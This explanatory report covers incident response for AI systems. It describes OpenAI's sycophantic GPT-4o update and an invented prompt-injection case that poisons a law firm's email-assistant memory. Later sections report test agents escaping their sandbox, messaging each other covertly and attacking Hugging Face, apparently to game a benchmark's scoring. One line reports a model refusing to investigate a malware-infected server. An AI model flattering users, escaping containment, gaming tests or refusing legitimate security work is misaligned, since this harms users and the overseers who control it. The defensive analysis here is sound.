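The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers and becomes more likely to repeat the highly rated ones. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main rating, which had kept the model from being sycophantic. The new version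 flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh this impression against good test results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

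| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late Sunday | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because the fault was common and the test measured the wrong thing. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn better ones, so a good score was weak evidence that the answers were good. The rollout was also too quick to limit the damage, since the two days of monitoring came after the update had reached everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy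 in GPT‑4o*.

In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised more user testing before release. The software developer Simon Willison found it thin, but he compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second account, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, and said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to offer volunteers an optional early testing phase in some cases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

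Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models already had a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A security team makes the same mistake if it forbids an assistant to forward client files and then measures only the average quality of its answers.

The case also shows the value of making a quick partial fix before a full rollback. The new system prompt reduced the harm within hours, while the rollback took a day. OpenAI could roll back without much hesitation because the update had not closed a security hole. The company also learned of the fault within days, whereas a guardrail that had begun to miss a rare attack might have stayed in service much longer.

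### Changes the deployer doesn't control

A deployer that uses a hosted model may receive an update without knowing it. The model name in its software is often an alias, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. The deployer can instead pin one fixed version, usually by using a dated name.

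All nine providers in the study offered fixed or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a changelog, and only two of those eight marked changes that affect safety. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in its safety report. One person scored the providers from public documents and a colleague checked the evidence, so the results cover what companies disclose, not how carefully they work internally.

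Even a pinned model isn't completely fixed, because the provider can change the guardrail or system prompt around it. Providers have some reason to keep quiet about a new filter, since details help attackers. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers at least log changes to these components publicly within a set time.

Deployers can detect some changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hosted models the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two successive 24-hour periods:

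S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. The researchers reported a change when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 model services at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None affected OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change, although Nebius, a hosting company, said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, provide the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't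 need those probabilities. It uses prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model alters the text. A deployer could use either method to decide when to rerun its regression set.

As with connectors, pinning a model version prevents most surprises but keeps that version's known flaws. It also only postpones the change. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, deployers still using it there had to move.

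A forced move to a new model can break the deployer's defences. Suppose the law firm's output filter looks for client names in one field of the model's structured reply. If the new model puts its reply inside another object, the filter may find nothing to check and let everything through. The new model can also be more vulnerable to particular attacks, as Franco's results for Fable 5.1 suggest.

### Acceptance tests

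Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that deployers test each new model version before accepting it. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of behaviours that must hold, each with a measurable limit. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, runs each test several times, and records the model's name and the time. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with that group's limit. If one group fails, the deployer holds the update back for review, even if the others pass. It can then change its prompts or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and test again.

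In their example, an assistant that writes code for databases must pass more than 95% of its functional tests, follow the required output format every time, and produce no security violations.

The evidence for the proposal is slight. The researchers ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models through Anthropic's website, three to five times each. Code for logins and database queries stayed mostly stable from model to model, but structured output often changed. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in an extra object, the kind of change that would defeat the law firm's filter. This shows that grouped tests can find problems an overall score would hide, but not that a company using the gates would have fewer failures.

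One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a security test the next day. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign that the model changed without notice, but chance could also explain it. A model that passes a test 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing four runs in a row, and Chishti's team saw other prompts pass in one run and fail in the next. They also cite a 2023 fall in the share of GPT-4's code that was directly runnable, from 52% to 10%, as a change without a new version. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study reporting that fall had compared two different versions.

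Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and cannot measure how much of the model's behaviour their prompts cover. A more basic problem is that a gate works only with pinned versions, since a deployer that uses an alias can only discover the change afterwards. When the new version contains a security fix, refusing it leaves the old vulnerability in place, so the deployer should test the old version against the same attacks before deciding.

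### What a rollback can't undo

Rolling back an update brings back the flaw it fixed. If the law firm's supplier withdraws a new guardrail because it blocks too much mail, the email attack that the guardrail was built to stop will work again. More attackers may know about the attack by then, because the release can reveal what it fixed. The supplier should add another mitigation when it rolls back, such as stopping the assistant from attaching files. Sometimes the supplier can keep the new guardrail for messages from strangers and return to the old one for everything else.

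NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of its framework for secure software development, recommends that systems return automatically to the last configuration known to work when an update fails, and that they be protected against unauthorised rollback to vulnerable versions. Automatic rollback could undermine that protection if attackers can influence what triggers it. They might flood a new guardrail with odd but harmless requests, pushing its refusals over the limit that triggers a rollback and bringing the old version back. It is safer to halt the rollout automatically and let a person decide whether to restore the old version.

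A rollback has to restore the earlier model, system prompt, guardrail and settings together, because an old guardrail may not be able to process a new model's output. Rolling back does not undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending emails or saving notes to the assistant's memory.

A provider can't roll back a model whose weights people have downloaded, as Marketing AI Institute notes in its comment on the GPT-4o case. The provider can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but private copies and the models others have built from them remain. Attackers can also keep the flawed version deliberately. The problem is milder for guardrails that customers run on their own servers. The maker can offer an update, but some customers will stay on the old version to avoid disruption, which CISA, FBI and ACSC warn can leave them without important security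 fixes.

Even hosted models can remain available after their developers retire them. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic's retirement date and served a Cohere model for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. The hosting company Replicate keeps old versions available, each under a unique code computed from its contents. This lets a deployer return to exactly the version it tested, but it may also keep flawed versions in use.

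### Fallback modes

When neither version is safe, the deployer can run the assistant with fewer abilities, though a breach may require a complete shutdown. CISA, FBI and ACSC describe disabling part of a system as a common alternative to stopping a whole deployment. The law firm could remove the send tool, so that the assistant writes drafts and a lawyer sends them. If the flaw involves text from strangers, the assistant could ignore outside mail but keep searching the firm's own files. Ordinary code, not the system prompt, has to enforce these limits.

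Handing requests to a person works only if enough people are available. If the assistant handles 2,000 emails a day and passes on 5% of them, staff receive 100. At five minutes each, these take more than eight hours. Staff who fall behind will start approving drafts without reading them, and the attack can then succeed. The firm should try the fallback on an ordinary day to find out how much work it creates and whether the disabled tool is really off.

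## Planning and carrying out the response to an AI breach

A fallback mode limits further harm, but after a breach responders also have to find out what the attacker obtained, remove whatever the attacker left behind and decide when to restore the assistant's tools. Preparation makes all of this faster, and some of it is impossible without preparation, such as reviewing logs of the breach if the system wasn't set up to keep them.

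Three organisations have published general guidance on responding to AI incidents. CoSAI's framework of October 2025 is the most detailed, with tables of roles, log fields and step-by-step playbooks. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets out design principles. Microsoft describes how its teams handle AI incidents.

### What has to exist before a breach

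Somebody must have the authority to switch off a model or tool. In CoSAI's table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and the team consults lawyers and informs the communications staff. The commander coordinates the specialists and, as Microsoft points out, need not know the most about the technology.

This division suits a long incident, but the team should consult after the shutdown, because attacks can keep succeeding while they wait for a lawyer to call back. A law firm could give the analyst on duty advance permission to act, depending on how serious the incident is. The severity levels below are an invented example.

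| Level | Example | First action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The guardrail blocked a planted email | Save the email and look for similar ones | Analyst on duty |
| Medium | A planted instruction is in the assistant's memory, but no data has left | Turn off sending and isolate the memory | Analyst on duty |
| High | A client's file has reached a stranger | Turn off all tools and revoke the assistant's credentials | Analyst on duty, who then calls the commander |
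| Critical | Data is still leaving and nobody knows how | Shut the assistant down | Analyst on duty or commander |

The severity levels depend on what the attack reached, because the same fault can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. Microsoft gives the example of a model that produces wrong answers, which is more serious when the answers are about medicine than when they are about trivia. Microsoft also advises against penalising people who raise a false alarm, since an unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with a late one.

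The off switch has to work even if the assistant is compromised. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges than the AI system. Telling the assistant in a chat to stop sending mail is not a reliable off switch, because the attacker's instruction may override the request.

The firm also needs a contact at the provider who can confirm which model version was running and preserve the provider's records. The firm should keep the contact details and the response plan outside its mailboxes. If the assistant reads everyone's mail, the attacker could get the team's discussion of the breach the same way they got the clients' files, so responders need a channel that the assistant can't read.

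Clean copies must cover every component: the system prompt, the guardrail, the connectors with their exact versions, the document index and the memory. A firm that hosts its own model also needs a clean copy of the weights. The AI Safety Institute suggests keeping a continuously updated record of these components, how they depend on one another and which containment measures are available for each. A responder can then see, for example, that turning off a search service would also affect the billing assistant.

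Rehearsals show whether the response plan works. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, as well as practical drills in which the team measures its response times. For a drill, the firm could plant a harmless instruction in a test account's memory, such as a request to end every reply with the word "heron". The team would then have to find the instruction, list every conversation it affected and restore a clean copy. A drill can reveal practical problems that a discussion would probably miss, such as the only person with access to the memory store being on holiday.

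### Logs and their privacy cost

CoSAI lists twelve fields that an AI system should log. The table shows those that matter most to an investigator.

| Log | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the system prompt | Which instructions reached the model |
| Raw outputs | What the assistant wrote, which a rerun may not reproduce |
| Model name and version | Whether the model changed during the incident |
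| Retrieved documents | Where a planted instruction came from and which conversations loaded it |
| Tool calls and their details | What the assistant sent, opened or changed |
| Identities | Which person or service account was behind each action |
| Time and session number | The order of events across different services |

The list has no separate field for changes to memory. An assistant that keeps notes also needs a log of each note it writes, edits or deletes, with the text that prompted the change. Otherwise an investigator may find a malicious note but be unable to tell which email it came from.

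These logs create a privacy risk. If a law firm's assistant handles 200 requests a day and the firm keeps the full text for 90 days, the log holds 18,000 requests, many with confidential client material. A thief could get that material by copying the log, without attacking the assistant.

Microsoft points out that, to protect privacy, AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and remove identifying details, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises organisations to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. CoSAI likewise wants them to decide at the design stage how long the system will keep data.

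One compromise is to keep the full logged text for a few weeks, encrypted so that two people must act together to read it, and to keep times, identities and document numbers for a year. When the firm declares an incident, it stops the automatic deletion. Storing a document's number instead of its text saves space and exposes less, but it only works if the firm also keeps old versions of documents. Otherwise an attacker can edit or delete the planted file, and the number will lead to a harmless document or to nothing.

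If the conversations will later be used to train a model, the log also needs to show which ones went into the training data. CoSAI considers this essential because a planted instruction could otherwise pass from an ordinary conversation into a model's weights after the team has cleaned up everything else.

### Where the guidance differs

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft puts stopping the harm first and runs the investigation in parallel. The right order depends on whether the containment measure destroys evidence. Turning off the send tool destroys none, so the team should do it at once. CoSAI lists resetting an assistant's memory as a containment measure, but this would erase the main evidence, so the team should copy the memory first.

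Opinions also differ somewhat on how much to switch off. The AI Safety Institute judges AI systems by observability (how well people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (how precisely they can restrict it). If operators can stop a system but can't see what went wrong, they tend to shut down more than necessary. The institute therefore wants responders to isolate the smallest possible part, such as one data source or one agent function.

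This is a good aim once the team knows how the attack works, but it is risky before then. A team that isolated only the obvious tools could leave open a route like EchoLeak's image request. It is safer to restrict the assistant broadly at first and restore functions as the investigation clears them.

The approaches differ most on whether a person or an AI decides how to respond. The AI Safety Institute describes an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident, choose the smallest effective containment measure and have the system carry it out. In one of the institute's hypothetical scenarios, the response is complete before anyone intervenes. Microsoft keeps a person in command and uses AI to spot unusual outputs, enforce content policies and summarise discussions. CoSAI also has a human commander, with AI helping to gather and summarise evidence.

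Microsoft gives the most specific timeline. In the first hour, its teams block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and extend the restrictions. After that, they work on lasting repairs, such as an updated classifier. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful in the first stage but a losing strategy in the long run, because attackers adapt.

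Microsoft also covers responders' wellbeing, which most security plans leave out. People handling AI incidents may have to read or view violent and exploitative material for days, which can harm them and impair their judgement. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks, structured handovers and learning from teams that moderate online content. Responders might need these measures after someone jailbreaks an image generator, but are unlikely to need them after the theft of a settlement letter.

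### A poisoned memory, from first alert to closure

In this invented example, twelve property lawyers at the firm share an email assistant with a common memory. On 3 March, a stranger posing as a records company emails one of them, politely asking for copies of settlement letters to be sent to an "archive address". The assistant saves the request as a team preference. A week later, an automatic job copies the note into a summary of the team's working habits. On 17 March, the assistant sends the attacker the first letter.

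At 09:10 on 24 March, the mail system flags three messages to a domain the firm has never emailed. The analyst on duty checks the log of tool calls and finds that the assistant added the address without the lawyers asking it to. She declares a high-severity incident.

In an ordinary breach, the first sign is often malware or a login from an unfamiliar place. Here the assistant used its own account and permissions for a task it performs every day. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man notes that AI incidents can look like ordinary ones but have different triggers and evidence. Alerts from AI systems also need checking before anyone treats them as proof. In Microsoft's playbook, according to TechInformed, a jailbreak flag counts as a possible attack, and more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour are worth investigating, though an automated workflow can produce the same pattern.

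**Disabling the tools.** Two minutes later, the analyst uses a switch in ordinary code to stop the assistant from sending mail. She also blocks image loading and link previews, in case the attacker is using them to get data out. The lawyers can still send mail themselves.

**Preserving the evidence.** The team copies the memory with its history, the document index, the system prompt, the settings, the logs and the original email, and asks the provider to preserve its records. The team calculates a checksum for each copy so anyone can later confirm nobody has altered it. It also records who handles each copy.

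Investigators of ordinary breaches copy disks and logs, and can often run the attacker's program again to see what it does. Rerunning an AI assistant is less reliable for finding out what it did, so investigators depend on its recorded outputs and tool calls.

**Revoking credentials.** The team cancels the keys that give the assistant access to mail and documents. In many ordinary breaches, this locks out an intruder who has stolen a password. Here the attacker never held a key, but cancelling the keys stops the assistant from acting on his behalf. The team also replaces any passwords or access links in the leaked letters, since the attacker has those.

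The team quarantines the assistant's shared memory by blocking the assistant from reading or writing to it, and stops the job that produces the summaries. Deleting only the note would have left the copy in the summary.

Replacing the model, restarting the assistant or returning to an earlier model version wouldn't solve the problem either. The malicious instruction is stored as text outside the model, and the system would feed it to whichever model runs next. Engineers who are used to replacing infected machines could easily assume otherwise.

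**Tracing the effects.** The investigators first trace the note back to the email that caused it and search the firm's other mailboxes for similar messages. They then find 640 conversations that loaded either the note or the summary. Settlements came up in 38 of them, and in 11 the assistant sent a letter to the attacker. The letters concern five clients.

Many systems record which files an intruder opened, but a record that the assistant loaded a malicious note doesn't show that it followed the note's instructions, so the investigators have to read its recorded actions. Replaying the 38 conversations couldn't show which clients to warn, because different conversations might leak data the second time. The firm's lawyers should start working on notifications now, because legal deadlines may already be running.

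Microsoft (2026) recommends that investigators also find out which agents the organisation runs, how it has configured them, what data they are allowed to use and whether they used that data as intended. At the law firm, investigators could find that a second assistant, for the finance team, also reads the property lawyers' summaries.

**Removing the cause.** The team deletes the email, the note and the copied summary, and rebuilds the index. A similar email could still plant a new note, so the team also adds a rule in ordinary code that prevents text from outside the firm from changing the memory unless a lawyer approves the exact note.

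**Rebuilding.** The firm restores the memory from the copy made on 2 March, the day before the email arrived. If it had kept copies for only two weeks, every copy would contain the malicious note. A firm therefore needs to keep copies for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

The restored memory lacks three weeks of legitimate notes. The team adds back the notes that came from the lawyers' own instructions and leaves out those based on outside mail until someone has read them. The team can tell them apart only because the log recorded where each note came from.

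The team retests the rebuilt system in a sandbox. It first confirms that the attack works on a copy of the old system, then tries the same attack and several variations on the rebuilt one. It also simulates many days of work, because the original note did nothing for two weeks and an ordinary test that sends an email and checks the immediate reply would have missed it.

The firm restores the assistant's access in steps. The assistant starts by searching the firm's own files. Two days later it may write drafts, and after a week it may send mail within the firm. Permission to write to outsiders comes last, and a lawyer has to approve any new address.

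The team keeps a close watch throughout. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair. At the law firm, the malicious note led to a leak in 11 of 38 settlement conversations (29%). If a copy of the note had survived and caused leaks at the same rate, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing nine such conversations in a row without a leak. Nine conversations without a leak are therefore fair evidence that this instruction is gone, but not that the memory contains no other malicious instructions.

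The commander closes the incident when the team has traced all 11 letters, the tests have passed, the watch period has ended without another leak and someone has accepted the remaining risk in writing. CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks that looks for weaknesses in the system without blaming individuals. The firm adds the malicious email to its regression set and checks whether an earlier alert could have caught the first letter on 17 March.

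CoSAI has also published a playbook for memory attacks in a format that software can run. It isolates the session, alerts the response team, analyses the suspicious entry, removes or relabels it and records the incident. But it has no steps for revoking credentials, tracing affected clients or testing the repaired assistant. A team should treat the playbook as a starting point and add these steps. CoSAI's general guidance covers credentials and testing.

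### AIR, an agent that responds to its own incidents

The property lawyers' assistant leaked letters for a week before anyone noticed. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for trouble after each of an agent's actions and tries to repair any damage immediately.

A developer writes each AIR rule in three parts. The trigger names the tool that activates the rule, the check describes an incident in plain language, and the remedy lists what to do about it. One rule applies whenever an agent runs Python code. Its check is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and its remedy is for the agent to delete the copy and look for others.

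After each action, the agent uses its tools to inspect its surroundings and decide whether a check applies. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a preventive rule, such as one against copying system files into user folders. From then on, AIR compares every plan with this rule and blocks matching actions.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had dealt with it. The totals below are sums of their results across the types of risk.

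| | Code | Simulated home | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks tried | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of the 122 that could be | 134 | 43 |
| Repeats prevented by a new rule | 535 | 138 | 43 |

The code agent's perfect repair rate covers only about a fifth of its incidents. Xiao and colleagues excluded the rest because nobody could undo them, for example when the agent had posted a sensitive file online. An email assistant has the same problem, since it can't take back an email that a stranger has already read. Checking after each action can stop a second leak, but preventing the first requires a check before the assistant sends anything.

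AIR's preventive rules appeared to work well in a test that ran a sample of tasks three times. For the code agent, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. Because all three rounds used the same tasks, the result shows that AIR can prevent a known incident from recurring, but it is weaker evidence that AIR can prevent new ones.

AIR also takes time, on average about 7 to 12 seconds to detect an incident, 11 to 26 seconds to repair it and 36 to 94 seconds to write the new rule. A human team would be far slower, but AIR made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long in the simulated home and the browser. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a small, fast model for the checks or running them only after actions that look risky.

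None of 85 harmless tasks set off a false alarm. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%, or seven false alarms daily for an assistant that performs 200 tasks a day. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks, so it may not have reached the actions most likely to cause a false alarm. The researchers didn't report how often the automatically written preventive rules block harmless work, which matters because the rules stay in force.

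AIR's main weakness as a defence against attackers is that the agent carrying out the task also judges whether something has gone wrong. If an injected instruction causes the agent to treat a stranger as an approved recipient, the agent may make the same mistake when it checks for a leak. Some tests included phishing emails and misleading text, but Xiao and colleagues don't report an attack designed to fool AIR's checks. They acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person.

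Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. One of AIR's example rules requires the agent to delete a phishing email after closing it. For the law firm, that would remove the best record of how the attack began. A safer remedy would save the logs before changing anything, then move the email to a folder that the agent can't read.

### SecRespond, a test of AI investigators

AI agents can also help a human team investigate after a breach. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten cloud servers that the researchers had set up and then hacked. For each server, the model received a copy of the disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan.

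Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions triggered an alert. To find the rest, a model had to search the disk for traces. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints covering what a good investigation should find and fix. Three language models graded each report on detection and on the quality of the repair plan. A human expert regraded a sample and agreed closely with them.

| Model | Detection score | Repair plan score |
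|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and none fully dealt with any of the ten servers. A typical plan included killing the malicious program or deleting its file, but not replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection or checking that the server still worked normally. In the law firm's incident, the equivalent would be deleting the malicious note without looking for the copied summary.

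The models were also weaker at finding the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a reboot or cleanup, such as hidden scheduled tasks. They averaged 58.8% on these, compared with 75.4% for malicious files, programs and network addresses. A conventional disk scanner scored only 2.1% on the same mechanisms. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the models with human investigators, so the results don't show whether a model could replace one.

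Claude Opus 4.7 refused every request to investigate one of the ten servers, which a self-spreading malicious software package had infected, so its average covers only the other nine. A team should find out during a drill whether its chosen model will examine malware, and have a second model available in case it won't.

The breached systems were ordinary servers and included no AI assistant. Investigating an assistant's poisoned memory requires different skills, such as recognising a malicious instruction in a polite business note. The models only wrote repair plans, so the scores don't show how safely they would carry one out. Newer models may do better, since scores mostly rose from one release to the next.

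### When the evidence attacks the investigator

An AI investigator has to read text that the attacker wrote, including emails, file names, log entries and stored notes. Any of these could contain a prompt injection aimed at the investigator. For example, the attacker might claim in the malicious email that the security team planted it as a test, and ask any AI system examining it to close the case and delete the copy. CoSAI warns that AI forensic tools can become targets and recommends running them in a sandbox.

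If an attacker compromises an AI tool that is investigating a breach, the damage depends on the tool's access. A tool with read-only access could still give a false account of the breach and make the team stop searching too early. A tool that can also delete files or change permissions could destroy evidence or let the attacker back in. These tools often have more access than the system they are examining, so a successful attack on one could be worse than the original breach.

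David C favours giving an assistant that reads a stranger's text no more power than the stranger has. The same rule applies to a model investigating a breach. It should work on a copy of the evidence, with no internet connection, no live credentials and no ability to send or delete anything. A person can carry out its recommendations separately.

A person should also be able to check the model's findings. If the model reports that 11 letters left the firm, it should list the matching log entries. A simple program can independently count outgoing messages to the attacker's exact address, and it doesn't follow instructions in the emails. Asking a second model to review the first one's conclusion gives less protection, because both may read the same malicious text and make the same mistake.

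The AI Safety Institute's Incident Judge would be particularly exposed, because it is meant to read evidence from the affected system and then control that system. It could be reasonably safe if it were limited to a short list of reversible restrictions, such as turning off a tool. An attacker might still trick it into shutting down a useful service, but couldn't use it to grant themselves access. A human should still decide whether to restore access.

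SecRespond measured how thoroughly models investigate, which doesn't show how well they resist instructions planted in the evidence. A firm can test that resistance in its own drills by putting a harmless instruction in a log or email and seeing whether the model follows it.

### How much evidence supports the frameworks

Most of the advice from CoSAI, Microsoft and the AI Safety Institute comes from expert judgement and from practices developed for ordinary breaches. Much of it seems sensible even without experimental evidence. For example, a team can't trace a stolen letter without records of outgoing mail. But none of the three gives measurements showing that organisations which follow its advice contain AI incidents sooner or lose less data.

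Microsoft describes its own practice, which is an advantage, but gives no figures for how long its incidents lasted before and after it adopted the three stages. The Japanese institute supports its approach with examples of invented companies that do well with its system and badly without it. It presents the book as a conceptual framework and leaves practical implementation guides for later. CoSAI's recommendations are concrete enough to test, but its quarterly exercises and review deadlines are matters of judgement.

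The closest thing to experimental evidence comes from AI agents. When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies from AIR and let agents work out their own, the repair rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Repairs also took about 30% longer. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written procedure based on an incident response team's experience, and on one server GPT-5.4's score for its repair plan rose from 26% to 83%.

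Written procedures can also narrow an investigation too much. With the same procedure, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points on one server and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues think the model probably stopped searching after the last category listed. A human team with a checklist could do the same, but these experiments don't show how often that happens.

Researchers could test the frameworks by giving similar teams the same simulated breach and having only half the teams use the playbook. They could compare how long each team took to contain the breach, what share of the planted notes it found and how much harmless work it interrupted. Until someone does this, a firm's best evidence is its own drill results. If the team took three hours to turn off the send tool in March and ten minutes in June, the plan has probably improved in at least that respect, though the team may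 also have learned what to expect from the drill.

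## How the responses to the 2026 breaches went

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Both companies published detailed accounts of their response, and outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour, so the breach is unusually useful for judging response plans. Three other breaches that came to light that year are less well documented, but some of the delays look similar.

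### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

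The agents all had access to Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' access tokens that were already publicly exposed. They used these tokens and some flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run commands on its servers.

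The break-in lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one place to having administrator access in several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's figures help explain why they looked outside the sandbox. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. According to the IT company noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the outside researchers put more weight on a different aim, concluding that the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference affects the repair, because locking the solutions away wouldn't stop an agent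 from studying the scoring program.

The agents did little damage given how deep their access was. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently connected with the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one of the timeline's writers as saying that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a trial mode that changes nothing. A malicious attacker with the same access would have had no reason to be so careful.

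### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table lists the main events from the two companies' accounts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
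| 5 July | After Artifactory crashes, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
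| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably the attackers and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

The decision of 27 June, made two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. A network scan would normally alarm a security team, but it is less surprising when the agent's task is hacking. However, the responders had also found agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, and it was not meant for either. If OpenAI had decided in advance that any such use would end the test, the on-call staff wouldn't have had to judge how serious it was.

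The response on 5 July followed the usual advice more closely. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, it removed the password the agents had shared and blocked the faulty functions it knew about. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website through it less than 47 hours later. Like AWS's first patch for Kiro, the repair closed the known route but left others open. Agents also found a new way to leave messages, by writing them into folder names.

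The research model had also learned from the earlier failures. OpenAI says these agents were trained partly while the first message board and the route to the internet existed. Rebuilding Artifactory removed what the agents had put on the server but couldn't remove what the model had learned. OpenAI also admits that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board when testing resumed.

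### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them, but the system noticed the attack too late to prevent most of it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority as it should have.

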